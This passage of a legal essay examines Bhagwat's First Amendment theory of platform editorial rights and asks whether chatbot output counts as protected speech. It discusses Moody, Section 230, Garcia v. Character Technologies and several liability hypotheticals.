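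Some critics argue that the major platforms do not need editorial rights because the platforms claim not to moderate ideologically. Bhagwat replies that that claim would be irrelevant even if true, because platforms still use algorithms to shape what users experience, if only to make it more engaging, and the First Amendment protects entertainment as well as politics.

He also says that it is untrue, because bans on hate speech, electoral falsehoods and even nudity involve ideological choices. Facebook discovered this when it had to decide what to do about photographs of breastfeeding and the wartime picture known as "Napalm Girl". In a footnote, he concedes that much depends on what "ideological" means, and that there appears to be no evidence of platforms favouring liberal over conservative content.

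He also replies that it is "a logical error to condition constitutional rights on their exercise". People who own no gun still have Second Amendment rights, and a printer who has accepted every pamphlet so far may still refuse the next one.

### Including, excluding and ranking

Bhagwat distinguishes a platform's positive editorial right to include content the government dislikes from its negative right to exclude content the government wants carried. He would protect the positive right more strongly, because silencing speech is the usual way governments manipulate public debate. Forced inclusion does less damage as long as the platform can disown the content and say the government required it.

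He would therefore let a state require platforms to show polling hours, or the locations of shelters in a natural disaster, but not messages against smoking or encouraging voting. To require a warning label on a post, the government would have to prove that the problem is serious and urgent, the post is false and the label is true. The Supreme Court has sometimes described compelled speech and compelled silence as constitutionally equivalent, but Bhagwat doubts that it means this, given how many disclosures the law already requires from businesses and political campaigns.

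Ranking is hard to place in this scheme. A law requiring platforms to show posts in chronological order would neither remove nor add content, so by Bhagwat's reasoning about labels it should be a lighter burden than a ban. But it would also take away much of a platform's ability to create a distinctive experience, which is one of his main reasons for recognising editorial rights.

Whether ranking counts as speech also affects who is liable when a recommendation causes harm. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 statute, shields platforms from liability for what their users post. In another chapter, *Some Ways Forward* (2025), Bhagwat describes a case in which a ten-year-old girl died attempting the "Blackout Challenge", which encouraged people to make themselves pass out, after TikTok's algorithm recommended a video of it to her. In August 2024 the Third Circuit let her mother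 sue over the recommendation. The court relied heavily on *Moody*, reasoning that a platform's protected curation is distinct from the users' content that Section 230 covers.

Bhagwat treats the law here as unsettled. His theory gives TikTok a possible reply, though he does not make it himself. He regards editorial rights as separate from the right to speak, and says that interfering with a platform's choice of third-party content does not suppress the platform's own speech. If he is right, the First Amendment could protect a recommendation without making it TikTok's own speech under Section 230.

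Bhagwat is sceptical of most laws that would increase platforms' liability. In 2021, Senator Amy Klobuchar proposed removing the Section 230 shield for health misinformation that platforms promote by algorithm. In *Social Media as the New Gatekeepers* (2025), Bhagwat argues that her proposal would probably violate the First Amendment, because it would push platforms to block any post that even arguably fell into a disfavoured category of protected speech. He thinks Congress should seriously consider a narrower 2024 bill that would shield platforms only if they took reasonable steps against stalking, harassment and violations of intimate privacy, including pornographic deepfakes (realistic fabricated images or videos of actual people).

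### Whether the two positions fit together

The 2017 article counted providers' lack of ideological blocking against them. If it is a logical error to make constitutional rights depend on whether they have been exercised, the article made that error. It is also internally inconsistent, since Bhagwat had already faulted the D.C. Circuit for relying on much the same history.

Providers' commercial motives don't distinguish them well from platforms either. Bhagwat writes in the 2025 book that platforms host speech to attract users and sell advertisers access to those users, and that it makes no difference to a platform whether a post favours the government. Ranking posts to keep people watching looks about as commercial as charging websites for faster delivery, and newspapers also want to make money.

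Market power is a better distinction. Someone whose broadband provider blocks a website may have no other practical way to reach it, while a group that Facebook expels can move to Telegram or Truth Social. (Its audience may not follow, which makes this alternative less valuable than Bhagwat suggests.)

He would most likely answer that providers are conduits and platforms are not. The book draws this distinction between platforms and internet providers such as Comcast, on the ground that companies design platforms to give users a specific experience. This would explain the different results without relying on history or motive. It also fits the traditional idea of a common carrier, whose customers decide what to send and where.

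But this answer makes the right depend on how a company sets up its service, and a provider could choose to sell a filtered connection. The two judges who upheld the net neutrality rules accepted this in 2017, when the D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case, writing that the rules would not apply to a provider that openly offered customers a filtered service. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, dissented. He argued from the cable cases that providers have editorial rights and had not lost them by failing to use them, which is very close to what Bhagwat now says about platforms. As a justice, Kavanaugh joined the *Moody* majority in full.

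It seems best to keep the 2017 test but drop two of the reasons Bhagwat gave when applying it. A court would still ask whether editorial control serves democracy in the circumstances, and would consider what the service offers its users and how easily they can leave. Broadband providers would probably still lose. A future platform might also lose if it became as hard to avoid as the only cable into a house.

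### AI moderators and the editorial analogy

Justice Barrett cast one of the five votes for the part of *Moody* about feeds, but wrote separately about automation. If people at a platform decide to exclude a certain kind of post and build an algorithm to find it, she thought the First Amendment protects their judgment, even if software does most of the deleting. She left open whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and rely on a language model to determine what is hateful. Justice Alito, who disagreed with the majority's reasoning, asked whether decisions that even an AI system's programmers cannot explain are as expressive as human ones.

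In defending ranking, Bhagwat stresses human control, noting that platform owners constantly adjust their algorithms for ideological as well as business reasons. That argument fits Barrett's easier case. His theory may offer more protection in her harder case than her question implies, because he also argues that public debate benefits when users can choose between coherent packages of content, as they can between Fox News and CNN. An AI moderator that applied a consistent idea of hatefulness could produce such a package without any employee judging individual posts.

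The same argument works badly for a feed that shows each person whatever will hold their attention longest. No two users get the same selection, and nobody has decided what views it should express. Bhagwat could still defend the feed as entertainment, but comparing it to a newspaper's editorial line would do little to help him.

Other scholars think the comparison with newspapers is wrong for platforms generally. Kyle Langvardt argues in *Can the First Amendment Scale?*, whose abstract The Volokh Conspiracy published, that leaving editorial discretion alone promotes free speech at newspapers, which handle relatively little content, but threatens it at a company like Facebook, which handles millions of items a day. Bhagwat uses scale to argue the other way. He notes that Facebook reportedly reviews three million flagged items a day, and warns that a duty to explain each decision in detail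 could force platforms to stop moderating.

An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that courts should decide what the First Amendment covers through normative theory, not through "a collection of ill-suited analogies". It discusses *Zhang v. Baidu.com*, in which New York residents who promoted democracy in China alleged that Baidu, the dominant Chinese search engine, had removed their websites from its American results at the Chinese government's request. A federal court accepted Baidu's argument that its choice of results was protected speech.

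Bhagwat shares the essay's preference for theory, and *Baidu* is an awkward case for his theory. If the allegations were true, Baidu was using an editorial right to help a government hide arguments for democracy. Bhagwat would presumably answer that letting American officials decide what a search engine must show is even more dangerous, since he regards government as the gravest threat to free expression.

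The Regulatory Review's *A New Approach to Understanding Content Moderation* (2025) describes an alternative from Langvardt and Alan Rozenshtein. They would have courts stop asking whether platforms are "editors" and instead weigh the burden on expression against the government's reasons in each case, considering the interests of platforms, users and the wider public. Courts would also consider a platform's size and whether it presents itself as neutral or curated. Bhagwat asked a similar question about how broadband providers present themselves in 2017, but he used it to decide whether the First Amendment applied at all. A platform that lost on that question would have almost no constitutional protection for its choices, while under Langvardt and Rozenshtein's approach the government would still have to justify the law.

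## Output generated by AI

A ranked feed consists of posts that people wrote, but no person writes a chatbot's answer, and often only the user reads it. Bhagwat's *Killing the Messenger* (2025) has no chapter on generative AI, and he does not appear to have said elsewhere whether its output is "speech". One can still apply his definition to that output, though he might not accept every result.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

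The first court to face the question of whether AI output is protected speech left it open. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app on which people chat with artificial characters, alleging that a chatbot had caused her 14-year-old son, Sewell, to kill himself. According to the University of San Francisco's *AI and the First Amendment*, Garcia said she had not connected the changes in his behaviour with the app, which was then rated suitable for children under 13. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's output was protected speech, which its users had a constitutional right to receive.

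In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech" at that stage. She also allowed product liability claims over defects in the app, but not over ideas expressed in it. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the ruling on speech unfortunate. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) described Conway's conclusion as "in the teeth of law and logic".

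Conway decided less than this criticism implies. She found only that the company had not yet explained why words assembled by a language model are speech, and the company could have tried again later in the case. It settled instead, leaving the question without a definitive answer, as Lyons (2026) notes in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* Three First Amendment experts were still debating the question at Vanderbilt Law School in November 2026, according to Lensing (2026) in *Silicon Speech*.

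Bhagwat had complained that courts never ask whether a use of words is "speech", but Conway did ask. The answer mattered because, if the chatbot's words were not speech, the company could not use the First Amendment to defend itself against a grieving mother's claims.

### Whether anyone is communicating

Bhagwat's definition requires communication between people, so the first question is whether anyone, such as the company that made the system, is communicating through its output. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that when a system like ChatGPT produces text, nobody with First Amendment rights communicates anything. His reasons are that the system has no constitutional rights, and that its makers designed it to be able to produce almost any statement, including ones they have never thought of or would reject. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy, in *Speech Certainty*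 (2025), propose the more general rule that people are speaking in the constitutional sense only if they know what they are saying when they say it. Developers don't meet this condition, because they can't know in advance what text a language model will produce for a particular user.

The digital rights group EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology replied to this kind of argument in a joint brief in *Garcia*, arguing that output can reflect the expressive choices of a chatbot's creators and users. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said at a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel (2026) that some of what developers do is expressive but that neither extreme is right.

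A company's rules for its chatbot are a better candidate for speech than the chatbot's individual sentences. Bhagwat could treat a company's instructions on how its chatbot should discuss abortion as an exercise of editorial rights, since they help create a coherent service that users can choose or avoid. A law ordering every chatbot to praise the governor would override the company's editorial choices. But the company intends no particular message when its chatbot tells someone how long to boil an egg. The Spence test requires an intended message, and Bhagwat calls the test's requirements "an intuitively reasonable definition" of expression.

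A user who chats alone with a language model is rather like a diarist, because no other human takes part. A judge who treated the model as a participant in the conversation would have to make an assumption about machines. That assumption would be as contested as the theological one that Bhagwat wants judges to avoid making about solitary prayer.

A diary, unlike a chatbot, tells its author nothing new, but Bhagwat excludes diaries because writing one isn't a joint activity. On a strict reading, a private chat with a chatbot isn't a joint activity either. A student who argues with a friend about socialism is engaged in speech, but the definition seems to leave out the same argument with a chatbot. This is awkward for Bhagwat, who covers private conversation because citizens form their political values there, and many citizens may now form some of those values by talking to chatbots.

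### Drafting with AI

A user who means to publish is in a much stronger position. In *Producing Speech* (2015), Bhagwat considered laws that restrict making material for later communication, such as bans on recording public officials in public places and "ag-gag" laws, which forbid making records of farming operations. He argued that the First Amendment protects such activity because protecting communication would mean little if the government could stop people from preparing it, and because the Press Clause provides a textual basis. But making speech involves conduct that can do serious harm, so he thought the protection should be limited and probably weaker than for communication itself.

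An activist who uses a chatbot to draft a leaflet fits this account well. In a footnote to the 2017 article, Bhagwat adds that the Press Clause might protect the use of computers because they are an essential tool for creating mass communications. The same reasoning seems to apply to language models. A state that banned AI drafting of political material would therefore have to justify the ban, even if the drafts were not yet speech. Salib reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, grouping AI output with activities and tools that help people speak, such as listening and loudspeakers, which the First Amendment protects less strongly than speech.

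According to the Columbia Journalism Review, if courts gave AI-assisted work no protection at all, the government might force journalists to disclose sources, confidential information or even their prompts. Bhagwat's theory offers journalists some help, because their prompts, like notes for an article, are often preparation for speech.

The same exchange with a chatbot can prepare one person to speak and merely satisfy another's curiosity. Suppose two people ask how a city's zoning law works, and one later writes to the newspaper about it. A law that regulates the chatbot affects both, and nobody can tell them apart at the time. Bhagwat's treatment of worship services suggests a solution. He thought a ban on all services was far too broad if its aim was to exclude only their noncommunicative parts. A court could likewise find that a law stopping chatbots from discussing zoning with anyone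 is far too broad.

### The right to receive information

Many defenders of AI output start with the audience's rights, so they don't have to identify a speaker. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson accept that a program has no rights of its own and that its creators' rights may provide some protection, but they put more weight on users' rights to listen and to speak. In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (2024), Sunstein likewise argues that restrictions on AI may raise serious constitutional issues when they affect human speakers, writers, viewers, listeners or readers.

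A remark in Bhagwat's 2017 article counts against this. He writes that the First Amendment "has not generally been thought to protect" acquiring information. He cites *Houchins*, the county jail case, and *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), in which the Supreme Court held that reporters had no special right to interview particular prisoners.

In both of those cases, people wanted the government to open its own institutions. The Court has been more generous when the government stands between a reader and a willing source. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law under which the Post Office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court based its decision on the addressees' rights, so it did not need to decide whether the foreign publishers had any. *Stanley v. Georgia*, the case about films kept at home, also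 recognised a right to receive information and ideas. Consumers brought the challenge that led to the 1976 ruling on drug-price advertising.

The right has limits. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors wanted to hear Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist who had been refused a visa. The Court acknowledged their First Amendment interest but deferred to the government's power over immigration. Even so, Bhagwat's remark is too broad as an account of the law. It also fits poorly with his 2015 article, since someone who films a police officer is acquiring information.

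*Lamont* helps the listeners' side most, because it separates the reader's right from any right of the sender. But a person had written the pamphlets in that case. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) rely on this kind of difference between human writing and AI output in *Intentionally Unintentional*. They argue that AI models lack intentions, so their output is not speech and users cannot have a free speech right to receive it. Their conclusion about users follows if the right to receive depends on somebody's speech. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson would say that the reader's interest in the information is enough.

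Bhagwat's text supports Atkinson and colleagues, but his argument from popular sovereignty supports the listeners. EFF warns that without protection the government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. If private chats fall outside coverage, such a ban might only have to pass rational basis review, which is a very bad result for a theory about democracy. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, also defends protection by comparing it with a system in which officials decide what answers AI may give.

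The Supreme Court's decision in *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992) might prevent that result, because it bars the government from discriminating by viewpoint even among fighting words. But fighting words are spoken by one person to another, so a court would have to extend the rule to AI output. Bhagwat could also argue for protecting thought as an adjunct to speech, a possibility he left open. The simplest solution would be to treat a reader's access to political, scientific and cultural material as covered, whoever or whatever produced it. That would keep his concern with citizenship but give up the requirement that people communicate with each other.

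### Faulty instructions and professional advice

Even if AI output passes the first part of the test, it must also be relevant to democratic citizenship. Bhagwat's discussions of product liability and professional advice are the closest guides to whether it is.

A chainsaw manufacturer may be liable for injuries caused by mistakes in its written instructions, and a chart maker may be liable for injuries caused by a bad chart. Bhagwat thinks existing doctrine cannot explain why nobody treats these as free speech cases. A chart isn't commercial speech, because it is itself the product being sold, like a browsing history. Falsehood doesn't explain it either, since in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Court gave substantial protection even to a man's lies about having won the Medal of Honor. Bhagwat's explanation is that such instructions and charts have no connection with democracy or culture.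 He adds that the public interest in compensating injured people is plain.

Professional advice is a harder case, because doctors, lawyers and therapists do much of their work by talking, but American courts have heard malpractice claims since at least the 1790s. Bhagwat puts most of malpractice law outside First Amendment coverage because it enforces uncontroversial standards of competence. But he thinks the First Amendment does cover professional speech when the rules concern contested values. One of his examples is a Florida law that restricted doctors from asking patients about guns. A three-judge federal appeals panel upheld it three times, each under a different standard, before the full court struck it down in 2017. His other example is conversion therapy, which attempts to change a person's sexual orientation. He says courts should demand substantial evidence of harm when reviewing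 bans on it, but not that the bans must fail.

The Supreme Court has since reached results closer to Bhagwat's, but by different reasoning. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it ruled against California over a law that required pregnancy centres opposed to abortion to post notices about state services, including abortion. The Court refused to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection, but it left malpractice law alone as a regulation of professional conduct that burdens speech only incidentally. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a counsellor challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors, and the Court refused to treat her talk therapy as mere conduct. Bhagwat had criticised an appeals court for using the conduct label in a case about a similar ban. But the Court still uses that label to explain malpractice law, whereas he would say that most incompetent advice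 has nothing to do with citizenship.

### Five outputs

If a user asks for an essay on immigration, reads it and posts it under their own name, the First Amendment covers the post because it reaches other people and concerns politics, whatever the source of its wording. Austin and Levy's rule would also cover it, since the user knows what the essay says. Their rule would not cover a thousand essays that someone set up a program to publish unread, but Bhagwat's definition might if that person chose the position the essays argue for. Coverage of an essay that the user reads and then deletes is doubtful for the same reasons as coverage of any private chat.

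Suppose a user photographs a mushroom, and a chatbot wrongly says that it is safe to eat. Under Bhagwat's approach, the First Amendment fairly clearly would not stop the user from suing, because the advice works like a faulty chart.

A real case about mushrooms, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), went the other way. Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate what they had picked and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to hold the publisher liable. It compared an aeronautical chart to a compass and the book to a work about how to use one, and it was unwilling to burden the exchange of ideas. It also suggested that software which fails to produce the result it was designed for might count as a product. Bhagwat could accept the distinction, because he considers scientific knowledge relevant to citizenship, and an encyclopedia contributes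 to that knowledge in a way that identifying one person's mushroom does not.

Treating the answer as protected speech need not leave the user without a remedy. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, stresses that First Amendment protection doesn't make chatbots immune. On Lyons's view, though, the court would have to consider how liability affects speech, whereas on Bhagwat's it could go straight to negligence.

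**A therapy-like conversation** is the least clear of the five cases. A state might require chatbots to direct suicidal users to a crisis line. This requirement resembles an ordinary standard of professional competence, which Bhagwat would leave to the state, but it also compels a message and so may need its own defence. One state might also forbid chatbots to tell teenagers that homosexuality is wrong, while another might forbid them to say that it isn't. Both laws would be ideological, which brings the professional speech they restrict within Bhagwat's definition of "speech".

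But the counsellor in *Chiles* was a person talking to her clients. If a chat with software isn't communication between people, a state that needs strong justification to silence the counsellor would need almost none to silence a chatbot offering the same counselling. Bhagwat warned that professional regulation could become a mask for "state manipulation of the values and beliefs of citizens". The strict reading of his definition would permit such manipulation as long as the state restricted only machines. Sunstein's approach would avoid this because it is based on the effect on human listeners and treats viewpoint-based restrictions as a distinct kind.

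**A private person's compiled data.** A user asks an AI system for everything it can find about a former colleague, and receives a file with the colleague's address, daily routine and purchases. For Bhagwat, this resembles a sale of shopping records, and a state could restrict it to protect privacy. The First Amendment might cover much of the file if the colleague were a senator. It might also cover a file that a reporter compiled for a story, because compiling it would be preparation for speech. Under *Sorrell*'s broad language about creating and disseminating information, a court might well cover all three files. Salib would find no protected speaker behind the output in any of these cases, though the person requesting it could still claim the weaker protection that Salib gives to listening.

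Bhagwat would very likely want the First Amendment to allow restrictions on sexual deepfakes of private people, given his interest in the 2024 bill on intimate privacy. His argument about revenge porn doesn't fully support this result. Someone who makes a deepfake of a stranger has betrayed no confidence and revealed no true private fact, so Bhagwat would have to rely on the intrusion alone.

He also agrees with the Supreme Court's 2002 decision to protect "virtual" child pornography, which appears to show minors but involves no actual ones. The two positions are compatible because a deepfake uses the face of an identifiable person, who is harmed by it. But that distinction again depends on harm. Defamation law would cover a deepfake that viewers take for a real recording, and defamation already lacks full First Amendment protection. But defamation law does little for the victim when the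 poster labels the image as fake.
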